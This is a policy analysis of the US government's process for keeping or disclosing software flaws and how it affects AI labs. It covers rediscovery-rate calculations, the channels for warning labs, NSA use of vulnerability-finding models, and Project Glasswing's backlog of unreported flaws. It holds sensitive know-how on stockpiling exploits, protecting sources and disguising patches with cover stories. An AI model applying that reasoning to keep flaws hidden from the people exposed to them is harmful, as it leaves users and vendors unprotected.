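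If hostile use of a flaw would cause $100 million of harm to ordinary companies, the government's case for keeping it secret depends on the rate. At the lowest rate, the case is strong and the government should keep the flaw secret. At 18% it could barely justify doing so, and at 50% it should disclose the flaw.

Suppose that a few AI labs also run the product, and that the theft of one lab's best model would do $1 billion of harm to the lab and the country. The possible loss rises to $1.1 billion, and the expected harm is about $31 million a year even at 5.7%. There is now a fairly clear case for disclosing the flaw, although keeping it secret was an easy decision before the labs were included.

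The rediscovery rate is probably also higher for flaws in the software that protects AI labs. Ordinary bug hunters look where bounties are good or code is easy to get. A foreign intelligence service that wants a lab's model weights will study the specific programs that protect them, with more skilled people and more time. Neither of the 2017 rates reflects such a targeted search.

The calculation may also seriously overstate how much of the loss disclosure prevents. If a product is full of flaws, fixing one may not stop a determined attacker for long. Ablon and Bogart raised this possibility as an argument for stockpiling. *The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs* (2023) provides some evidence against it. The study found that discovering and patching flaws in Firefox and Chromium, the open-source basis of Chrome, makes it harder for attackers to find others. Browsers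 are a favourable case, since their makers pay for bug reports and push updates to users quickly. The effect might be quite different for cluster software with no bounty programme.

The loss is also hard to estimate. Katie Moussouris, formerly a senior security strategist at Microsoft, told Zero Day that even Microsoft struggles to work out who is exposed, because other companies build its code into medical devices, banking machines and much else. She doubted that the government could do better. The job would be easier for the software that AI labs run if the labs supplied product lists in advance.

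### What AI has done to the odds

If AI makes flaws easier to find, r should rise. There is now plenty of evidence that it does make them easier to find.

University of Maryland's *Mythos Exposes a Bigger Problem in Critical Infrastructure Cyber Defense* reports that Anthropic's Mythos Preview model found thousands of serious flaws without human direction, including zero-days in decades-old working code. An agency would once have felt quite safe keeping a flaw secret if it had survived decades of human inspection. In July 2026, Microsoft's monthly security update covered 622 flaws, three times the record it had set in June.

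Attackers have these tools too. The newsletter Resilient Cyber reported that Google's threat analysts had confirmed the first documented case of attackers using an AI model to find and exploit a zero-day, which got around two-factor login. Labs can watch for that kind of use when they sell access to a model, but not when people run the model on their own machines. Aspen Digital, a policy organisation, noted that a researcher had already used Kimi K3, a model anyone can download, to find new flaws. American and British government testers had judged Kimi K3 well below the best models at hacking, so people evidently don't need a top model to find new flaws.

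Some of the early excitement about Mythos was overdone. According to Resilient Cyber, one of its most celebrated discoveries was a known flaw that was in its training data. Daniel Stenberg, who leads development of the file-transfer tool curl, had Mythos examine curl's 178,000 lines of code and thought the results were no more advanced than those of existing tools. The main reason may be that people have tested curl heavily for years, leaving fewer flaws to find.

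The best numbers on how often attackers exploit AI-found flaws come from VulnCheck, a company that tracks exploitation. CyberScoop's *AI-assisted security tools are finding more bugs* (2026) reports that VulnCheck identified 1,061 AI-found flaws from the first half of 2026, and that attackers had exploited 14 of them (1.3%). The rate for all flaws in the period was about the same. The big AI bug-finding programmes started only in April and May, so the count includes little of their work.

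VulnCheck's 1.3% is the share of published flaws that attackers used. To judge the risk of stockpiling, the board needs to know how likely someone else is to find a flaw that the government has told nobody about, which the 1.3% doesn't measure. The figure is also a poor guide to the chance of hostile use, because most published flaws are of little interest to an attacker, whereas an agency keeps a flaw because it works.

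The published figures also lag behind what people have found. Infosecurity Magazine's *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild, Research Shows* (2026) reported that Anthropic had counted more than 23,000 findings in Project Glasswing, its programme for finding flaws in other organisations' software, but only 126 had become published CVEs. The rest may be minor, mistaken, or waiting for a fix. If any of them is also in the NSA's stockpile, rediscovery has already happened without appearing in any public count.

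If hostile services were rediscovering many secret flaws and using them, a growing share of exploited flaws should show signs of attack before publication. VulnCheck found evidence of exploitation on or before the day of publication for 23.4% of newly recorded exploited flaws in the first half of 2026, down from 28.9% in 2025. There is no sign yet of a surge, but these figures include only attacks that defenders notice, and careful services are hard to notice. Attacks after publication did get faster, with the median time to exploitation falling from 120 days to 80.

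The rediscovery rate has very likely risen, but no public figure shows by how much. Google Threat Intelligence Group found that AI is also changing the types of flaw people discover, which is another reason not to rely on the 2017 rates. The agencies could estimate the current rate by running public AI tools on the products in which they hold flaws and counting how many of those flaws the tools find. They could then publish the percentage without naming any of the flaws.

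AI also makes flaws easier for agencies to find, which weakens the case for keeping any particular one secret. If the NSA can find a replacement in a week, it gives up much less by disclosing. That depends on the NSA having good tools. Uren (2026) argued in *America's Next Top (Cyber) Model* that the NSA and Cyber Command need access to every American AI company's models, since nobody can predict which will be best at hacking.

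### Proposals to change the process

Healey and Daniel's September 2026 call to move beyond the VEP carries some weight because Daniel ran the process in the Obama White House, and the numbers also support it. In fiscal 2023, the VEP led to a little over three disclosures a month. If American agencies searched with AI and submitted even 1% as many flaws as Anthropic has reported from Glasswing, the board would have 230 cases to review.

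The yearly review of kept flaws also looks too slow. At a yearly rediscovery rate of 50%, someone else would find half of the flaws before the board reviewed them again. Reviewing every three months would reduce the risk of rediscovery between reviews to about 16%, roughly the same as with a yearly review and a yearly rediscovery rate of 16%.

Healey (2026), in *Driven by AI, the Future of Cybersecurity Will Resemble the Past*, suggested that AI might also change the kind of harm, with widespread flaws again causing more incidents than deceptive intrusions do. He recalled the Slammer worm of January 2003, when the investment bank he worked for cut itself off from the internet for a week. If he is right, the possible loss from keeping a flaw in a popular product secret rises along with the chance of rediscovery.

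Others want disclosure to become more organised. *Vulnerability Disclosure in the Age of AI* (2026) calls for a coordinated national and international effort by governments, vendors, infrastructure operators and emergency responders, and points to AI-enabled bug-finding in China as well as the United States. It also raises the problem of old systems that vendors no longer support. Disclosure can't do much for those, because nobody will write the patch. Rapid7 has asked for an updated VEP, among other reforms. It sells security products, so it gains when companies take flaws more seriously, though that doesn't make it wrong.

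Congress has come closest to rewriting the process with the PATCH Act, which would have created a statutory board under Homeland Security. Members of both parties introduced the bill on 17 May 2017, five days after WannaCry, but it never passed. Congress did enact a duty to report numbers. Zero Day noted that this is the only part of the process set in statute, so a president can change the rest without a vote in Congress. Healey told the same outlet that the default could easily change from disclosing flaws to keeping them secret.

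People still cite WannaCry and NotPetya when they argue for outside checks. *Auditing the Government's Vulnerability Stockpile* (2024), a law journal article, used both to illustrate the dangers of government hacking tools, and it treated the tools that agencies buy as a particular concern. No bill since the PATCH Act seems to have gone as far. The closest recent idea is Schlangen's proposal to send some of the flaws that reach the new federal clearinghouse through the VEP. That could make the problem worse for labs, because companies might hesitate to report a flaw to a clearinghouse that could pass it to a board with the power to keep it secret.

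A law with a firm presumption of disclosure would at least remain in force under a new president. It would not settle hard cases, because any workable version needs an exception for valuable intelligence, and much the same officials as now would apply that exception. Publishing how many flaws the government keeps secret each year, and how many of those others have found in the meantime, would probably do more good than appointing a new chair.

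### The case for keeping flaws

In 2016 Dave Aitel, a former NSA hacker, and Matt Tait, formerly of GCHQ, attacked the whole idea of the VEP in an essay for Lawfare. They argued that modern intelligence work depends on exploits and that disclosing them can expose the operations that used them. When a vendor patches a flaw, a foreign ministry can search its old records for signs that somebody used it. Disclosure may therefore end access and reveal years of past spying. People who shared this view welcomed RAND's low rediscovery figures the following year. In Motherboard's *Zero Day Exploits Rarely Discovered By More Than One Group, Study Finds*, Tait said the study had brought hard data to a debate that often relied on assertion and anecdote.

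Disclosure is also one-sided. Technology Decisions' *Zero-day software vulnerabilities revealed*, an account of the RAND study, argues that if an adversary doesn't know about a flaw, disclosing it lets the adversary fix its own systems while keeping its own secret flaws in reserve. The United States would give up a weapon and get nothing from the adversary in return. This is true, but it leaves out what American users gain from the patch.

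People who favour keeping more flaws secret can accept the U.S. government's presumption of disclosure and still argue that the charter's exception for overriding needs covers many of the flaws that agencies find most useful.

For an AI lab, the best argument for keeping a flaw secret is that the lab's own warnings may depend on the NSA using the flaw inside a foreign intelligence service's network. A patch would close one way into every lab, but labs could lose advance notice that the service has recruited an employee or plans to break in through another product.

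The break-even rule can include the value of these warnings. In the earlier example of a flaw in software that labs run, the expected harm was $31 million a year at RAND's rediscovery rate, and the intelligence value was $10 million. If access to the foreign service also gives a 5% chance each year of stopping a theft that would do $1 billion of harm, the flaw's value rises by $50 million a year to $60 million, and the government should keep it secret. But at a rediscovery rate of 18%, the expected harm is $99 million, which exceeds that value, so the government should disclose the flaw.

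The extra $50 million also assumes that every useful warning reaches the lab in time and in a form it can act on. If only one in four does, the warnings are worth $12.5 million a year, the flaw is worth $22.5 million in all, and disclosure is the better choice even at RAND's rate. An agency that keeps a flaw in order to warn labs, but doesn't warn them, leaves them exposed and gives them nothing in return. The argument applies only to flaws that agencies are using against the intelligence services that target labs, so it can't justify keeping a flaw that the NSA uses to read a trade ministry's email.

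## Channels for warning a lab without exposing the secret

An agency that keeps a flaw secret to watch a foreign intelligence service still has to warn the labs. It can choose among several channels, which differ mostly in how many people see the secret and how much of it the lab can use.

### Calls and reports to a named target

The simplest channel is the FBI. Headquarters sends a field office whatever the collecting agency has agreed to release, and an agent phones or visits the lab. This works best once an intrusion has begun, because the agent can name a machine or a stolen account and the lab can find the other details in its own logs. FBI policy has long favoured telling victims, even when that might disrupt an investigation or an intelligence operation.

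The best-known failure involved the Democratic National Committee. In September 2015 an FBI agent phoned to report that a Russian group called the Dukes had compromised at least one of its computers. The switchboard transferred him to the help desk, where a contractor wasn't sure he was a real agent and made only a quick search. The committee's leaders didn't learn of the intrusion for about seven months. Dutch journalists later reported that Dutch intelligence had been inside the group's network since 2014 and had passed what it saw to the Americans. If the FBI's tip came from the Dutch, that might explain why the agent had so little to say. A lab can easily avoid the same mistake by giving its FBI field office the name of a senior employee and agreeing in advance how to verify a caller's identity.

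In 2019 the Justice Department's inspector general also found that the FBI's records of whom it had notified were incomplete and unreliable.

Executive Order 13636, which President Obama signed in February 2013, was meant to make such warnings routine. It requires the Justice Department, Homeland Security and the Director of National Intelligence to ensure that agencies write timely, unclassified reports on cyber threats to specific targets. Justice and Homeland Security must then deliver each report to its target quickly. Any company can receive these reports, but classified versions go only to authorised operators of critical infrastructure. AI was not one of the sixteen critical infrastructure sectors the government recognised that year, so a lab would have to argue that it belongs to the information technology sector.

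Agencies must protect their sources when they write these reports, so a lab receives something close to a tearline that names it. The order also covers only cyber threats, so it doesn't require anyone to report that a foreign service wants to place a recruit on the team that trains a lab's models.

### Briefings for cleared staff

In a secure room, an official can sometimes share details that a tearline has to leave out. The lab's security chief leaves her phone outside, hears how the government knows about the threat, and can ask questions.

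Few people in industry can attend. The Homeland Security inspector general's *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (2025) reports that CISA maintained 1,991 active clearances for private-sector staff in 2024, 396 of them granted that year. That total covers every industry CISA works with, including banks and power companies. Labs that do classified defence work can also get clearances through that work, but a clearance normally requires American citizenship, and many of the people who build a lab's systems are foreign nationals.

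The government can grant clearances faster when it wants to. In April 2013 the FBI gave scores of bank executives one-day clearances, brought them into more than 40 field offices, and told them by secure video who was attacking their banks' websites. The government could do the same for the dozen or so people who run security at the leading labs.

The security chief still can't tell her engineers what she heard, but hearing the evidence makes her much more likely to order something expensive, such as halting a training run. The briefing should therefore include an agreed list of the steps she may take and the reasons she may give for them. Without this list, she might do nothing for fear of breaking the law, or do something that exposes the source.

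### Public advisories

A public advisory reaches every lab at once and requires no clearances. Because the adversary can read it too, agencies include only what they are willing to reveal.

The main example for AI labs so far is the NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (September 2026). The agencies accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024. They named many of the models and described how the companies gained access. Some requests went through cloud providers, or through resellers that automatically disguise the requester's identity. Others went through a grey market of proxies known as "transfer stations", and teams of developers shared premium subscriptions bought in bulk. When a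 lab blocked one route, the software switched to another.

That is a lot of detail for a public warning, but the agencies did not say how they knew it, and they gave no evidence for their judgement that the Chinese government was probably aware of the campaigns. Much of what they did publish may not have needed a secret source, because Anthropic had publicly accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of the same thing in February, based on its own records. As with the satellite pictures before the invasion of Ukraine, evidence that others already held helped the agencies issue a warning without exposing whatever they had collected themselves.

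The advisory's dates, however, are inconsistent. According to the advisory, DeepSeek drew on twelve American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models. One of the twelve is Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in September 2025, eight months after R1 came out. The agencies may have meant later versions of R1 and V3, or may have carelessly merged several findings. Anthropic can't tell from the advisory which months of its logs to search.

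The agencies recommended that labs look for suspicious accounts, such as new ones that immediately run at maximum usage; subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers, to make the stolen data less useful; and share information with other labs, cloud providers and resellers. Looking for suspicious accounts is sound advice, though a large lab was probably doing it already. Altering answers is harder because, according to the agencies, the Chinese companies check the quality of what they collect to detect such countermeasures. A lab that suspects the wrong account also gives a paying customer bad answers. Sharing information is probably the most useful step, since a campaign spread over several providers may look ordinary to each of them, but it depends on companies being willing to share.

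### Filters that someone else runs

A lab can benefit from a secret it never sees if a trusted company applies the secret on its behalf. Homeland Security's Enhanced Cybersecurity Services worked this way. The government gave classified indicators to a few telecommunications companies with cleared staff and secure facilities. The companies loaded the indicators into filters that stopped customers' computers from contacting the listed addresses or receiving the listed emails. A customer might learn that something had been blocked, but not what the indicator was or where it came from.

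Executive Order 13636 opened the service to all critical infrastructure sectors. In 2014 the department's inspector general found that it had grown slowly and that its indicators were inconsistent in quality. It is unclear whether the service still runs, so a lab shouldn't rely on it. The NSA offers defence contractors a similar service, which uses the agency's own intelligence and commercial lists to block look-ups of malicious web addresses. Labs with defence contracts may already qualify.

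In principle, such a filter could also protect a lab from a flaw that the government is keeping secret. If the NSA knows what an attack through the flaw looks like in network traffic, the provider can block that pattern without the vendor learning of the flaw. This protects only the provider's customers, and encryption will often hide the pattern.

A filter can still expose a source. If a provider blocks a server that a foreign service hasn't used yet, the service may notice that the provider's customers can't reach it. An agency can reduce this risk by waiting until the service has used the server at least once, but then the first victim gets no protection.

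Britain has a simpler version, the National Cyber Security Centre's Early Warning service, which is open to any organisation that signs up. An organisation registers its internet addresses and domain names in advance. The centre checks them against its feeds, some of which aren't available commercially, and tells the organisation if one of its machines seems to be infected. Because officials already have these details, they don't have to ask for them later and risk revealing what they know.

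### How well routine sharing works

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 required agencies to set up procedures for sharing both classified and unclassified threat information. It also protects companies from some lawsuits, including antitrust suits, when they share such information with the government or each other.

CISA's main tool under the Act is Automated Indicator Sharing, a free service that passes technical indicators between members' computers in real time. DHS OIG found that its membership fell from 304 in 2020 to 88 in 2023 and recovered only to 105 in 2024. Only 87 of the 105 were outside the federal government. The service costs about $1 million a month, or more than $100,000 a year for each member.

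The number of indicators shared depends on one or two big contributors. It fell 93% between 2020 and 2022, mainly because one federal agency stopped sharing over security concerns, according to SC Media's *Federal threat sharing system revival promised by CISA*. In 2024 it rose tenfold to more than 10 million, at least 8 million of which came from one private company. The members the inspectors interviewed found the service useful, but only ten of the 135 they approached gave feedback.

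A channel that carries only unclassified indicators would do little for a lab facing a capable foreign intelligence service, even if the channel were thriving. Agencies share top-secret indicators through a separate tool, according to IC OIG's *Interagency Joint Report on Compliance with the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act* (2025). For that report, seven inspectors general reviewed how the Act operated in 2023 and 2024 and concluded that sharing had improved and that agencies had classified indicators properly.

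According to DHS OIG, classifying indicators "properly" at CISA meant that analysts copied part of a report into a new indicator and gave it the same marking as the original. This shows that they followed the rules on derivative classification, but not that the indicator needed to be secret once it was separated from the rest of the report. The inspectors didn't estimate how many indicators could have gone out at a lower classification level, and they still found barriers to sharing. Mondaq's *IG report finds cyber info sharing works but barriers remain* described much the same result in an earlier joint report, where classification was one of the barriers.

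Congress has recently renewed the Act only for short periods. It lapsed from 1 October to 12 November 2025 and again from 31 January to 3 February 2026, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026). It would have expired again on 30 September 2026, but Congress extended it to 11 December, according to DiMolfetta's *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law* (2026). The House has passed a defence bill that would extend it to 2035, but Rand Paul, who chairs the responsible Senate committee, won't accept a long renewal without a ban on officials pressuring social media companies to restrict speech.

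The government could still warn a lab after a lapse, but the lab's lawyers would be more nervous about replying or about telling a rival lab what they had found. Michael Daniel, the former White House coordinator, now runs the Cyber Threat Alliance, through which security companies share intelligence. He told Roll Call (*Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate*, 2026) that he hadn't seen "too much change" in sharing so far, though the uncertainty may have put off newcomers, a group that includes most AI labs. Daniel also thought the Act's definitions could cover much of what AI requires, but he wanted Congress to add distillation attacks explicitly. Without that change, a lab that follows the September advisory and compares suspicious accounts with a competitor can't be certain that the antitrust protection applies.

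The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, heard similar worries from experts for a November report. According to Bureaucracy Times's summary of the report, uncertainty about liability is a key reason companies hesitate to share information about AI tools, and long-term protection is one of GAO's 16 policy options.

### Partnerships under NSPM-11

In October 2024 President Biden signed a memorandum that told agencies to give AI developers timely cybersecurity and counterintelligence information. President Trump's NSPM-11 replaced it in June 2026, and section 4(c) of NSPM-11 now covers such help. The White House gave the Secretaries of War and Energy, the DNI and the NSA's director 120 days, until 3 October 2026, to develop partnerships with "willing" companies. The partnerships may include threat intelligence, joint red-team exercises (in which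 testers play the attacker), help with vetting staff, joint research, and better physical and cyber security for data centres. Labs may also get technical support like that given to defence contractors, possibly including the NSA's filtering service.

Every item on that list is optional, and the memorandum gives a lab no right it could enforce in court. It also directs agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the administration's AI policies. Agencies can grant waivers of up to a year for certain reasons, including threat intelligence sharing. So a lab in a political dispute with the administration could keep a contract under which it receives warnings only if an agency head grants a waiver and reports it to the president's advisers.

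Help with vetting staff could address insider threats, which a cyber advisory can't. The FBI might check a list of people about to get access to model weights and tell the lab to keep one of them away. The lab would then have to act on a warning it couldn't explain, and might struggle to defend itself if the person alleged discrimination. Checking everyone with that access, and reassigning people more often than firing them, would reduce this problem.

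Red-teaming may be the cleverest way to warn a lab without revealing the secret. Testers who know how a foreign service plans to get in can try a similar route, and the lab can fix the weakness they find without anyone mentioning the foreign service. If the route depends on a flaw the government is keeping secret, the testers can start with access to the affected machine and see how far they get. Security companies routinely run these "assumed breach" exercises, so they attract little attention.

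The obvious place for this work is the NSA's AI Security Center, now renamed the Super Intelligence Security Center. Paul Nakasone, then the agency's director, promised when he announced it that it would help industry understand threats to its intellectual property (The Washington Times, 2023). The centre's web page, *Super Intelligence Security Center* (NSA), offers "Intel-Driven collaboration" with industry, but describes its purpose mainly in terms of national security systems and defence contractors. In October the centre joined other agencies in issuing guidance on preparing for AI-related incidents (NSA, 2026). No partnership under section 4(c) seems to have become public, two months after the deadline. *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that the NSA's deputy director also wouldn't say which companies take part in the agency's voluntary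 model-testing programme.

VandeHei (2026) reported in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had been in secret contact with the government since the summer. They had told the NSA and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing office in the Commerce Department, that they were making unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help break encryption. The administration asked them to pause the work, partly because intelligence officials feared China might steal it. The NSA then issued a public warning about encryption sooner than the companies had expected.

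The leading labs already have a channel to the NSA, and both sides kept a serious secret for months. But the important information mostly went from the labs to the government. The account doesn't establish whether officials gave the labs anything specific about Chinese plans to steal the work, or any help in protecting it. The same officials also delay the release of some models, which gives a lab a reason to be careful about what it admits to them.

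### One warning from start to finish

The channels are easier to judge with a case. Suppose that on Monday 7 December the NSA, which has access to a foreign intelligence service's network, finds a plan to break into an American lab in the first week of January. The service will use a flaw in a remote-access product that lets an outsider skip the login. The NSA knows the flaw well. The Equities Review Board agreed to restrict it in the spring, and the agency is using it to read a foreign ministry's mail. (The case is invented.)

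The report names an American target, so it should include an unclassified tearline. The table shows what the NSA would probably leave in after its review.

| What the NSA knows | After source review | What the lab hears |
|---|---|---|
| The lab's name | Kept | It is a target |
| The first week of January | Blurred, because only the plan gives the date | An attempt is likely in the coming months |
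| Which service it is | Generalised | The attacker is a capable state |
| The product the service will attack | Generalised to a type of product | Remote access is the likely way in |
| The flaw | Removed, because the board restricted it | Nothing |
| The server the attack will come from | Removed, because the service hasn't used it yet | Nothing, though a provider's filter might block it |
| High confidence, because the NSA read the plan itself | Kept without the reason | The government has high confidence |

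An FBI agent could pass this on by Wednesday, but the lab might well respond in the wrong way. A security team that hears "remote access" will think of stolen passwords and require a second proof of identity at login, which doesn't help against a flaw that skips the login. The team needs a compensating control, a measure that limits the harm from a flaw without fixing it, such as putting a separate gateway in front of the product or taking the product off the public internet. But a good engineer given such specific advice would realize that the login itself can't be trusted, and could then find the flaw.

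The VEP charter's two provisions for attacks under way may not apply yet, because a lawyer could argue that a plan for January is neither an active threat nor malicious use of the flaw. But the board can always meet early, and it has good reason to. When it restricted the flaw, it had to guess how likely a hostile service was to find it, and it now knows that one has.

Suppose the January attack has a 20% chance of succeeding and the theft would do $1 billion of harm. The expected loss is then $200 million, while the ministry's mail is worth $10 million a year, using the earlier invented value. Even if the NSA had also used the flaw to get into the foreign service, raising the flaw's value to the $60 million of the earlier example, disclosure would still be the better choice. The NSA might lose that access anyway, since a service that has found the flaw can protect its own machines against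 it.

If the board meets on Thursday and votes to disclose, the NSA can tell the vendor the next day. The vendor still has to write and test a patch over the Christmas holidays, and may not finish by January. So the lab needs the gateway whatever the board decides, and the argument over disclosing the flaw mostly affects the product's other users.

Officials also have to choose how many labs to tell. If they give the same advice to all 20 American labs that use the product, the foreign service can't easily conclude that someone leaked its plan against one of them. But the advice also gives 20 security teams a clue to the flaw, so if the board has voted to keep the flaw secret, it won't stay secret for long. Warning fewer labs protects the flaw better but puts the source at greater risk. Once the board has decided to disclose the flaw, officials can warn every lab because they no longer need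 to keep it secret.

The patch also needs a cover story, which AI has made easier to provide. A few years ago, a sudden fix for a flaw that an intelligence service was about to use would have looked suspicious. Now that Microsoft can fix hundreds of flaws in a month, the service may well assume that someone's bug-finding model found the flaw. The NSA can encourage that assumption by informing the vendor indirectly, as the charter allows.

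The best warning would therefore combine several channels. The lab's security chief would learn about the January date in a classified briefing. Her engineers would run an assumed-breach exercise that starts from the remote-access server, and they would install the gateway during scheduled maintenance. The vendor would be told about the flaw. The warning would be less effective if the collecting agency spent a week arguing over the tearline, the board waited for its monthly meeting, and an agent left a message with the lab's help desk on 23 December.

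### Proposals for a single centre

Warning a lab well requires the FBI, the NSA, the board and the lab to coordinate within days, and nobody below the White House has the job of making them do so. Several think tanks want to give someone that job.

In *Before the Next Mythos Moment*, Hersman (2026) argued for an AI threat fusion centre, where government and industry would routinely share information. She pointed to June, when the government forced Anthropic to take down two models over what the company considered a narrow jailbreak. She called the episode a "pickup game" because the two sides had no standard procedures or agreed facts. She was most worried about biology. Companies and agencies are used to sharing unclassified information about hacking, but they have no established way to discuss whether a hostile state is trying to use a model to develop a pathogen. The best evidence about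 that is also highly classified.

In their memo for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, Rosen and Covino proposed putting the hub inside ODNI. The hub would collect classified intelligence, and CAISI would contribute what it learns from testing models and from companies' reports. ODNI would build channels to agencies and industry at suitable classification levels. They also wanted the NSA to extend its industry partnerships to AI developers, which section 4(c) now more or less requires.

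A decent argument for ODNI is that it already oversees the collecting agencies and settles their disputes over tearlines. Trump has moved partway towards the idea by choosing Jay Clayton, the current DNI, to lead his Super Intelligence Task Force. VandeHei thought the NSA's hidden work on AI safety almost certainly influenced the choice.

But a hub can share only what the agencies let it share. If the CIA can still veto the release of its reports, ODNI will receive more reports without being able to tell the labs more. ODNI has also been losing staff, including in its coordination work. Geller (2026) noted in *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* that CISA, which has the most experience working with companies, has no visible part in the task force.

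The record of earlier fusion centres is not encouraging either. After the attacks of September 2001, states and cities set up dozens to share intelligence on terrorism. A Senate investigation in 2012 found that much of what they sent to Homeland Security was late or of poor quality, and that most of it had nothing to do with terrorism. Supporters disputed this and pointed to the centres' help to local police. An AI centre might do better because it would serve far fewer customers with a narrower problem. But it would hold a list of threatened labs and their weaknesses, which would make it a target.

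The labs may be the harder side to persuade. Hersman admitted that trust was low after the June episode. A lab that reported a near miss to the centre would be informing a government that can pull its models from the market. An ODNI hub would belong to an office that has orders to collect intelligence on foreign AI and a vote on which flaws to keep secret. A rule allowing officials to use such reports only for security would help if the labs believed it.

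A new centre would be most useful if it came with a deadline for deciding appeals. Directive 209 gives agencies 24 hours to answer urgent requests, but an agency can meet that limit by refusing, and appeals have no comparable limit. If the DNI had to rule within two days whenever an agency refused to allow a warning to an AI lab, the agency could still protect a source that was in danger, but it would have to justify the refusal to someone who doesn't run the source. The DNI could set this deadline by amending the directive, without a new centre or a vote in Congress.

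## Who receives the flaws that the labs' own models find

Warnings about flaws can also go from a lab to the government. For years, people who worried about secret flaws worried mainly about the NSA, which outsiders estimated had dozens. Anthropic's models have now found thousands of apparent flaws in other people's software that the company hasn't yet reported to anyone who could fix them. American agencies have set up ways to receive such flaws and to get early access to the models that find them.

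### Project Glasswing's backlog

Anthropic started Project Glasswing on 7 April 2026. Anthropic gave about 50 organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model it wouldn't yet release to the public, to search their own code for flaws. *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic's update of 22 May, reported that these partners had found more than ten thousand flaws of high or critical severity. Mozilla alone had found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox.

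Anthropic also ran the model on more than 1,000 open-source projects. That search produced the often-quoted figure of 23,000 findings, most of which no one had yet checked. The table's May figures for reports and patches come from a dashboard quoted at the time in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026). The later figures come from *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026), written for the security company VulnCheck nearly five months after the launch.

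| Open-source findings, all severities | 22 May 2026 | About the start of September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Found by the model | 23,019 | 26,153 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | about 2,500 |
| Patched | 97 | 202 in Anthropic's ledger, 421 on its dashboard |

Checking takes much of the time. Anthropic or an outside security firm has to reproduce each flaw, judge how serious it is, look for an existing fix and write a report. By May they had done this for 1,752 of the 6,202 findings that the model rated high or critical. Of those, 1,587 were real and 1,094 were high or critical. The maintainers, many of them volunteers, then have to write a patch, and some asked Anthropic to slow down.

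Between the two counts, Anthropic reported roughly 950 more findings in a little over three months. At that pace it would need about seven years to report the other 23,600. It will probably get faster, and it can drop findings that turn out to be wrong, but new models will keep finding more flaws.

Some experts doubt the quality of the findings. Bruce Schneier, in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, found the data suspicious and objected that Anthropic was asking for trust without giving details. Garrity noticed that the ledger listed more withdrawn findings (245) than fixed ones. Of the flaws that both the model and the maintainers rated, the model rated 91.5% high or critical and the maintainers only 51.3%. These are good reasons to discount the totals, but even if only half of the unreported findings are real, Anthropic has nearly 12,000 flaws that no maintainer has heard about. Most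 are surely less useful to an intelligence agency than the tested exploits it keeps.

The backlog gives a foreign intelligence service another reason to break into a lab, since a copy would give it leads on flaws in software used worldwide. Other people are also finding the same flaws. Garrity counted 18 that maintainers had already patched when Anthropic reported them.

### Early access for the government

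President Trump dealt with both the models and the flaws in Executive Order 14409, which he signed on 2 June. In Section 3, on the models, he told officials to design a voluntary framework through which a developer can give the government access to a "covered frontier model" for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, which the government can help choose (*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, Federal Register, 2026). The NSA's director decides which models are covered after consulting other officials, based on a classified test of a model's hacking abilities.

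Models that are better at hacking are more likely to be covered. The NSA therefore decides which models the government should see early, and these will tend to be the ones its own hackers would most like to use. Labs may not learn much about how their models scored, because officials share the assessments only "as appropriate".

Trump ruled out using this section to create a mandatory licence, so a lab can refuse to take part. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warned that the scheme would have gaps if major developers refused. It also described the review period as time for agencies to test models for offensive and defensive uses.

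The order doesn't mention the VEP, and Trump gave no instructions about flaws that officials might find during those 30 days, although a test on real software can easily turn up real flaws. The order makes access subject to appropriate "use" and nondisclosure requirements, so a lab could ask for a term requiring that every flaw found with its model be reported to the vendor. No such agreement is public, and the administration had not released the framework by mid-October.

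### The NSA and Mythos

The NSA, the agency with the most use for secret flaws, had access to Mythos before Trump signed the order. On 19 April, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the NSA was using Mythos Preview even though its parent department had blacklisted Anthropic as a supply-chain risk. CISA is the agency with the clearest duty to get flaws fixed, but two days later another Axios *Scoop* (2026) reported that it didn't have access, though Anthropic had briefed it on what the model could do.

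By 1 May the NSA was reportedly using Anthropic's Mythos model to look for flaws in Microsoft software (Curry, 2026, *NSA Tests Anthropic’s Mythos Model on Microsoft Security Flaws*). In June the *Financial Times* reported that the NSA was using Mythos in offensive operations with help from about six Anthropic engineers working inside the agency, according to Tom's Hardware's *NSA using Claude Mythos for 'offensive cyber operations,' report claims*. The newspaper relied on anonymous sources, and Small Wars Journal's summary of the report (*Financial Times*, 2026) described the offensive use as unconfirmed.

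The NSA would search for a flaw in Windows in much the same way whether it wanted to fix the flaw or use it, and the difference is whether it then tells Microsoft. Morgan Adamski, a former senior NSA official, warned in April that a conversation about equities was coming, meaning whether to disclose the flaws that AI labs' models find or keep them for offensive use. *IC Agencies Briefed on Anthropic AI Model* (2026), a digest that credits Defense One and Nextgov/FCW, paraphrases the remark.

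### A flaw the NSA finds first

Suppose the NSA gets early access to a lab's new model, uses it to search a popular hypervisor (the software that separates jobs on a shared server), and finds a flaw that lets one job read another's memory. The vendor doesn't know about the flaw and it isn't public, so the NSA has to submit it to the VEP, and the Equities Review Board can restrict it. This would be true even if the lab had found the same flaw, because the lab isn't the vendor.

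The lab may well run that hypervisor itself. Its model would then have found a flaw in the lab's own defences, and the government could keep the flaw secret from the lab. If the NSA runs the model on its own classified computers, the lab has no logs to check. Any lab engineers working inside the agency might see the flaw, but they presumably couldn't warn their colleagues.

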